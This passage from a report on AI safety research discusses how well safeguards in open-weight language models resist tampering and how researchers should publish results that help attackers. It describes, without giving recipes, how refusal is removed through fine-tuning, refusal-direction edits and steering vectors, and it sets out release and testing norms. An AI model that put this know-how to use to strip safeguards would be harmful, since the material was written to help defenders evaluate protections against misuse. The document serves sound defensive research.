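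One attack in *Deep Ignorance* seems to contradict this. The researchers searched for changes to the models' activations that would produce correct answers. These changes raised the filtered models' scores on multiple-choice questions, but did not help when the model had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the changes improved the models' test-taking, for example by making them better at spotting which option looked right. Shortcuts like this can work on multiple-choice tests, and always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original biosecurity questions. The researchers therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

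An edit could still bring out material that the filter missed, or facts that a model can work out from harmless text. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that removing information does not guarantee that a model will resist tampering. Filtered models still need tampering tests, as other models do.

### What filtering cannot stop

A filtered model can still use knowledge that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. Filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Adding circuit breakers to a filtered model stopped it from using the abstract, but no combination of defences they tested held up against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. This matters less when the text is easy to find because,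 as O'Brien and colleagues point out, someone who can look up the answer may not need the model much.

Filtering also does little about harm that requires no special knowledge. A model learns to write persuasive scam emails from the same text it uses to learn to write ordinary ones. O'Brien and colleagues discuss earlier attempts to filter out toxic writing, which sometimes left models less resistant to jailbreaks than unfiltered ones. They suggest that filtering works for precise facts found in relatively few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply. Open models still depend on refusal to limit these tendencies.

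Results in other fields are mixed. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that removing viral proteins from the training data made models worse at modelling viral proteins but not other proteins, and that this effect was larger in larger models. But Casper and colleagues cite a test on OpenAI's gpt-oss in which filtering was ineffective. They also consider it an open question whether filtering can separate closely related skills, such as attacking and defending computer systems.

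Ten thousand steps is also not much fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect data to be the bigger obstacle. WMDP's questions and the accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. Their models were fairly weak and had no chat training, so the same filter might leave more dangerous knowledge in a larger model that learns more from each document.

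In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also used some of the filtered-out documents to train the model not to predict such text. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They regularly interrupted ordinary training with a step that made the model slightly worse at predicting medical documents. They then measured how much medical text an attacker needed to make the model predict medical papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data.

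In the largest model, with about a billion parameters, the attacker needed 100,000 tokens after filtering alone and 2.09 million after filtering with suppression, roughly 20 times as many. A standard method for removing knowledge after training raised the figure only to 150,000. The advantage of suppression grew with model size, although the largest model used a gentler setting than the others, so the sizes aren't strictly comparable. Adding suppression also made the largest model slightly worse at biology questions.

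Even 2.09 million tokens is only about a ten-thousandth of the text used to train that model, and far less than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*. Yet filtering alone did far worse here. Much of the difference is probably because the two studies measured different things. Fine-tuning on medical papers teaches a model to predict medical papers, including their style and vocabulary, while answering questions about biological threats requires particular facts. The models here were also much smaller. Figures for tamper resistance from different studies therefore can't be compared directly.

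### Defences on a common benchmark

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) applied the same tests to 21 open-weight models, including five versions of Llama-3-8B with published defences. It used eight kinds of fine-tuning, two of them harmless, and one attack that alters the model's internal representation of a request. For each model and attack, it searched 40 combinations of settings for the most harmful result. A judge scored the answers from 0 to 1 for how far they complied and how specific and convincing they were.

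Every model, defended or not, had a worst harm score above 0.74. Two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, scored 0.86 or higher. Circuit breakers and most of the other defences made little difference. TAR lowered Llama-3-8B's worst score by 0.12, but before any attack the defended model got 18% on a difficult knowledge test, compared with about 45% for the original. Some of that drop came from not following the required answer format. The rest suggests that TAR's lower harm score may partly reflect a less capable model, which writes less convincing answers of every kind.

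Hossain and colleagues excluded attacks that reduced the model's score on this knowledge test by more than a tenth. Without that limit, the search could return settings that wrecked the model. One attack on Qwen3-8B made it look very harmful while cutting its knowledge score from 59% to 18%.

Defences did better against a weaker attack with fewer steps and only 2% harmful examples. After the researchers tuned a defence called Booster for this attack, the harm score fell from 0.56 to 0.07 for Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 for Llama-3-8B. Booster gave neither model useful protection against the full attack. It might still help a developer whose ordinary fine-tuning data happens to contain a few bad examples, but it would not stop someone who wants to remove the safeguard.

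None of the nine attacks in these results removes a refusal direction, so a defence could do well on the benchmark and still fail against the edits this report mainly covers. The results also don't include any models that rely on filtering.

### What a credible test must include

A developer who claims that a model resists tampering needs to say which attackers the claim covers. Qi and colleagues compare this to the ratings for safes, where TL-15 means that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A developer could similarly state how much data and computing power the attacker has, and which kinds of change the test allows. For open-weight models, the test should allow direction edits and fine-tuning on harmless as well as harmful data. If the safeguard is supposed to remove knowledge, testers should also supply that knowledge in the prompt, both with and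 without fine-tuning the model first.

Within those limits, testers should try hard to break the defence, choosing new settings for each model and repeating every attack. If an attack works in one run out of five, three runs will all fail about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), and ten will all fail about 11% of the time. Testers should report the worst result next to the average and say whether it comes from one altered model or from the best of many attempts at each request. They should also measure the model's ordinary ability before and after the attack, and have people check a sample of the judge's decisions, since changing the judge can move a result from 26% to 83%.

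Someone other than the developer should run the tests. According to a review by Casper and colleagues, cited by Hossain and colleagues, papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers found that the best defences resisted several hundred. Casper and colleagues think that developers can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently burdensome. The most useful tests would then measure how much more computing, data and expertise an attacker needs to get the same harmful ability from the defended model as from the original.

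## How should an interpretability paper report a result that helps attackers?

A paper whose result could help attackers should usually publish the size of the effect, how the authors measured it and how developers can reduce it, because developers need this to protect their models. The case for withholding is stronger for things an attacker could use without understanding the paper, such as an edited model. Researchers disagree about the cases in between, especially code and steering vectors, and about whether to publish or withhold by default.

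### How authors defend publication

Arditi and colleagues defended publishing the refusal direction on the grounds that attackers could already undo refusal by fine-tuning. This is reasonable for determined attackers, but less so for people who would never fine-tune a model themselves but will use an easier method or a model that someone else has edited. The thousands of models on Hugging Face with their safeguards removed suggest that many people want convenience, although nobody knows how many of the uploaders would have fine-tuned instead.

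Xiong and colleagues give a different reason for disclosing that harmless steering weakens refusal. They believe the weakness exists whether or not anyone publishes it. Since their steering vectors come from ordinary harmless data, developers may be deploying weakened models without realising it. The researchers accept that attackers could use the finding, but think defenders gain more. Their argument justifies publishing the finding but doesn't settle how much detail to include, because a developer can act on the warning without reading a steered model's answers about bombs. The paper's appendix nevertheless compares the original and steered models' replies to the same harmful requests.

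Goyal and Daumé chose to print no such replies and to report only aggregate safety scores. They share their code and data but withhold the intervention parameters that could weaken a deployed model's safeguards. This is only a small obstacle, since anyone can recompute an edit with the published code and 256 training examples. But withholding the parameters hardly hinders other researchers, and it stops people from weakening a model just by copying a finished vector.

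Young released far more. To test whether newer models resist the removal of refusal, Young produced 46 edited models and put 36 online for anyone to download. Young withheld five because the original developer's licence may forbid sharing them, not because of the risk of misuse. For the other five, users must log in and request access, but the site approves every request automatically. As Young acknowledges, this records who downloads the models but doesn't limit who can get them.

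Young's main defence is that other people had already published stripped versions of nearly all the same originals. Young found no such version of the original behind the five gated models, so the defence fails for those five, and gating with automatic approval does little to make up for that. Young also didn't test the existing versions of four other originals, and doesn't claim that they work equally well.

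Sharing the model files themselves lets other researchers study the exact models that Young tested. A stored recipe doesn't always reproduce them exactly, because some edits came out slightly differently when Young rebuilt them on other hardware. Researchers who develop defences also benefit from a fixed model to test against. But controlled access could provide both benefits. Young did keep the models' replies to harmful requests private, releasing only the judges' labels.

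### Naming a risk without reducing it

In a neighbouring field, authors acknowledge the risk of misuse much more often than they act on it. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) reviewed 54 papers that introduce AI agents for breaking into computer systems. These agents are a more direct hazard than a steering vector. Of the 54 papers, 31 acknowledged that other people could misuse the work, but only 8 gave specific countermeasures. Four of the eight withheld the code or restricted access to it, and the other four gave advice on defending against AI attackers in particular.

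The researchers took more care over their own experiments. About nine in ten papers described some precaution, such as running the agent in an isolated environment or having a person approve its commands. Nine papers reported getting round a model's safeguards, but none mentioned telling the model's developer.

Papers that released code or attack prompts acknowledged the risk of misuse more often than papers that released neither (19 of 27, compared with 12 of 27).

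The review measures what authors wrote, so it may understate the precautions they took. In 23 papers the authors didn't mention whether their code was available, and some may have withheld it for safety without saying so. Happe and Cito found protective steps in 38 of the 54 papers on their most generous count, which includes all unreleased code and general security advice.

### What conferences require

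Security conferences have begun to turn such expectations into rules. Happe and Cito compared the 2026 requirements of six of them. USENIX Security and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy require every paper to have a section on ethics. USENIX Security asks for the most detail. Authors must identify the people their work affects, weigh harms against benefits, describe mitigations or list the risks that remain, and explain why they went ahead. NDSS asks authors to anticipate harm from publishing the research as well as from conducting it. All six conferences can reject papers that don't comply.

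Of the six conferences, only USENIX Security and ACM CCS ask papers to discuss misuse, and only under certain conditions. Happe and Cito expect that authors will be able to satisfy most of the rules by describing harms without preventing any. They want conferences to ask directly about the conditions of release and about advice for defenders.

These rules also don't cover most research on steering, which tends to appear at machine-learning conferences. Papers there often carry similar statements. For example, Xiong and colleagues make their case in an impact statement, and Goyal and Daumé make theirs in a section on ethical considerations. But Happe and Cito's result echoes an earlier audit of broader-impact statements at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, which suggested that a norm alone doesn't make authors deal with harms.

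### Two starting points for release

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a more detailed procedure. It has four levels of disclosure:

| Level | What the authors release |
|---|---|
| 0: public | Code, data where the law allows, tests and overall results |
| 1: public with redactions | The same, without the prompts, weights or attack details that would help attackers, and with a reason for each omission |
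| 2: controlled access | Sensitive material, to vetted researchers who agree to terms |
| 3: delayed | A notice now that the material exists, and the material itself once the risk has fallen or defences exist |

Openness is the default, so anyone who wants a restriction has to justify it. A committee decides, and it includes at least the lead researcher, a safety reviewer from outside the study and an outside expert on the subject. It has to write down who could misuse the material, how likely and serious the harm would be, whether redaction or controlled access would reduce it, which level applies, and when to reconsider. Any missing part counts against the restriction. The members sign a public record of the decision. Anyone can challenge the decision, which triggers a second review by a committee with at least half its members new to the case.

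Navaie compares reporting a result that helps attackers to reporting drug research. Drug companies publish trial plans and side effects but not how to make the drug, and outsiders can still judge whether the evidence supports the companies' claims.

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) reject openness as a default in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. MLCommons, which develops shared tests for AI systems, used the benchmark to measure how well eight open-weight models resist jailbreaks. The team treated every release as irreversible because nobody can take back a published result. They judged each item by the worst harm it could realistically cause, whereas Navaie's committee would estimate the expected harm.

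They published an overall grade for each model, their scoring rules and the error rates of their automatic judge. They withheld the attack prompts, the code that generates them and the identity of the attacks. Authorised auditors can inspect the full evidence, and one member organisation has reviewed the attacks.

The team reports results for each kind of harm only as averages across all the models. The immediate reason is that the test used just 24 original requests for each kind of harm, and the judge still made too many mistakes for the team to give meaningful margins of error for individual models. They expect to publish a breakdown for child sexual exploitation later, because child-safety experts advised that it would help organisations that respond to such abuse. For weapons of mass harm, they expect to keep publishing only averages.

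Some of this secrecy protects the benchmark. If the prompts were public, developers could train their models to refuse those exact prompts and score well without making them safer. This concern matters less for a paper about one unsafe steering vector. The benchmark also covers only attacks typed as prompts, so applying its rules to edits is an extrapolation. Benchmark designers also disagree about secrecy. JailbreakBench, another benchmark, requires people who submit attacks to publish them so that others can reproduce the results.

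### The 2023 debate about interpretability

Interpretability researchers were arguing about publication before the refusal direction became widely known. They mainly worried that understanding models better would help companies build more powerful ones. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* considers H3, a new language-model design that some researchers feared had come out of interpretability work. The author doubted that H3 itself would speed up AI much, but still concluded that such side effects were a strong argument against publishing most good interpretability research. According to a comment on the case study, H3 helped prompt a wider discussion.

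*Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2023) is about efforts to work out the computations inside a model. It recommends publishing most of this work widely, but first sharing the results most likely to advance AI capabilities with a small group of trusted people and organisations.

Other researchers also contributed opinions. One would publish almost everything. Nate Soares wanted a large research community that shared its results internally and kept them from everyone else, but he didn't know how to create one. Stephen Casper argued that if work is too risky to publish, it's often better not to do it. Neel Nanda, later one of Arditi's co-authors on the refusal paper, thought the choice of research mattered more than the decision to publish, and was wary of secrecy.

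Choosing safer projects would do little to prevent side effects like those Xiong and colleagues found. A team working on answer length has no obvious reason to expect its vector to affect refusal, and may discover the problem only after building it. Soares's closed community would also struggle to contain a method as simple as subtracting two averages, since outsiders could easily find it themselves.

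*Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research* predicts that findings more useful for building stronger models will also be more useful for safety, because both uses depend on understanding the model. Research on refusal has a similar problem. People have used the direction that Arditi and colleagues described to strip safeguards from models, but defences such as ReFAT and decoys also start from it. Keeping the direction secret would have made both the attack and the defences harder to develop.

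The authors also expected a few publications to account for most of the impact. If so, several harmless publications in a row are weak evidence that the next one will be harmless.

### Replication, copying and repair

Defenders need enough detail to check each other's claims. Qi and colleagues could show that TAR was weaker than its developers had reported because the developers had released the model and the code. Such checks may be rare. In a pilot review of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent test of its main claim. Only one person classified the papers, and the sample is so small that the true share of papers citing such a test could be as high as 28%.

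Anyone who can run a model can use a finished file, but someone working from a description of the method has to write or adapt code, prepare examples and check that the edited model still works. Withholding the file therefore mostly affects unskilled users, and only until somebody else follows the description and uploads the result. That may take a long time for a difficult method, but an edit that needs only a few hundred examples could reappear within days.

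When researchers find a flaw in ordinary software, they often tell the manufacturer and wait before publishing so that users can install a fix. But waiting does little to protect model weights that are already public because, as Maple and colleagues point out, nobody can patch an open-weight model centrally.

Advance notice is still useful to some companies. A company that steers a model on its own servers can switch the edit off for every user at once, and a company about to release new weights can test and retrain them first. Happe and Cito want researchers who get around a model's safeguards to give companies this kind of notice.

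If nobody reports the weakness, developers will keep shipping weakened models, and attackers can benefit without knowing that the weakness exists. If a company steers its assistant towards JSON output and the assistant starts answering more harmful requests, users will find out by asking. Xiong and colleagues recommend treating a steering vector like a software patch. Developers would test the model with and without it before release, and again whenever they change the vector, its strength or where they apply it. Few developers would run these tests for a change of format unless someone had shown that such changes can be dangerous.

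### A worked case: shorter answers

Suppose a team builds a steering vector for shorter answers and applies it to an open-weight model. The average answer falls from 200 words to 120, as they intended. They then find that the model refuses only 180 of 400 harmful requests, down from 360. These numbers are invented, but Li and Kasneci's vector for shorter answers did make a model less safe.

The team first has to make sure that the loss of refusal is real, which is harder to judge when replies are shortened. A short refusal may lack the usual apology, so a program that searches for phrases could miss it. A short answer to a dangerous question may leave out the details that would make it useful. The team should therefore measure refusals and harmful content separately, and have people check replies from both the original and the steered model.

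They also need to know whether the vector itself causes the drop in refusals. One test is to prompt the original model to be brief. If that also halves the refusal rate, switching from steering to prompting won't solve the problem. Steering with random vectors of the same length would show how much of the damage comes from disturbing the model in any direction. Testing several strengths could reveal a weaker setting that shortens answers nearly as much and preserves more refusals.

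Goyal and Daumé's three kinds of specificity cover most of the remaining tests. The team should check whether the model still answers ordinary questions well, whether it refuses plain harmful requests, and whether it refuses them inside a jailbreak. Suppose, for simplicity, that every reply to a harmful request is either a refusal or harmful:

| Model | Plain requests refused | Disguised requests refused | Difference |
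|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| Steered | 45% | 15% | 30 points |

Maple and colleagues call this kind of difference the resilience gap:

resilience gap = share of safe replies to plain requests − share of safe replies to disguised ones

The gap is the same for both models, even though the steered one gives harmful answers to 85% of disguised requests and the original to 40%. A paper that reported only the gap would make the vector look harmless. Maple and colleagues treat safety without an attack and resistance to attacks as separate properties. The team should report each model's refusal rate both with and without the attack.

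Each rate also needs a margin of error. For a share *p* measured on *n* independent requests, the usual 95% margin is approximately

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a refusal rate of 45% on 400 requests, the margin of error is about 5 points, small enough to show clearly that refusal fell. If a paper split the requests by kind of harm and had only 24 in each group, the margin would be about 20 points, so a measured rate of 45% in one group could easily reflect a true rate of 30% or 60%. These margins account only for chance in the choice of requests, not for mistakes by the judge.

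The team then has to decide what to release. Their paper reports a warning that many developers can use, and the vector is a fairly weak tool for attackers, who can already remove refusal more completely. The table gives a reasonable choice for each item and shows where practice or proposals conflict:

| Item | What the team should do | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Overall refusal rates, controls and scoring method | Publish | Little |
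| Results for each kind of harm | Share with the model's developer | Navaie would publish unless a committee justified a restriction; Maple and colleagues withhold these results for individual models |
| Code for building and testing the vector | Publish | Goyal and Daumé share their code; Maple and colleagues withhold the code for their attacks |
| Original vector and its exact strength | Share with vetted researchers | Goyal and Daumé withhold such parameters; Young's argument from availability favours release |
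| Replies to harmful requests | Withhold from the public, but keep for auditors | Xiong and colleagues print examples; Goyal and Daumé and Young do not |
| Model with the vector written into its weights | Withhold | Young released most of the edited models |

Publishing the code is the right choice here because the method is only a difference between two averages, which other papers already explain. Withholding the code would make the result harder to check and would hardly slow an attacker. The team should leave out anything they wrote to find the setting that damages refusal most, and the wording of jailbreaks that worked unusually well on the steered model. Developers don't need either to learn that the vector is unsafe.

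The strongest reason not to publish the original vector is that developers who want shorter answers might download it and use it without reading the warning. The team could instead try a correction such as Li and Kasneci's and publish the corrected vector if it passes the same tests. That would give developers shorter answers and remove most of their reason to look for the original.

Recommending a corrected vector requires more evidence than warning about the original one, because an exaggerated warning only wastes some of developers' time on tests, while a failed correction may lead them to deploy an unsafe model with confidence. Navaie also ties the evidence to the stakes, asking for independent replication or adversarial testing when researchers claim that a method reduces the most serious risks. The team should at least have someone else attack the corrected model before recommending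 the vector.

Before publishing, the team should tell the model's developer and any company they know to be using the vector. Companies that run the vector on their own servers need only enough time to switch it off or replace it, and a longer delay would not protect copies of the model that people have already downloaded. Navaie's fourth level, delayed release, suits the original vector only if the team can name a condition for release that might actually be met, such as the model falling out of use.

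Someone also has to be responsible for the decision about the vector. Navaie's committee would give the team independent advice and leave a record that others could challenge, but finding two qualified outsiders for every restricted file would be hard for a small university group. MLCommons could consult its members, child-safety experts and people working on international standards. A group without those contacts might ask its university or the conference to hold the restricted files and handle requests, since access could otherwise end when a student graduates.

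These choices would change if the vector gave attackers something they couldn't easily get elsewhere. If the model's defence had withstood fine-tuning and every known direction edit, but the vector for shorter answers still halved the refusal rate, attackers would have no better tool, and even ordinary-looking code could give them what they lacked. The team would then have good reason to move the code and the exact recipe to controlled access, while still publishing that the defence had failed and how badly. Developers relying on that defence would need to know, even though nobody could repair the copies already in circulation.
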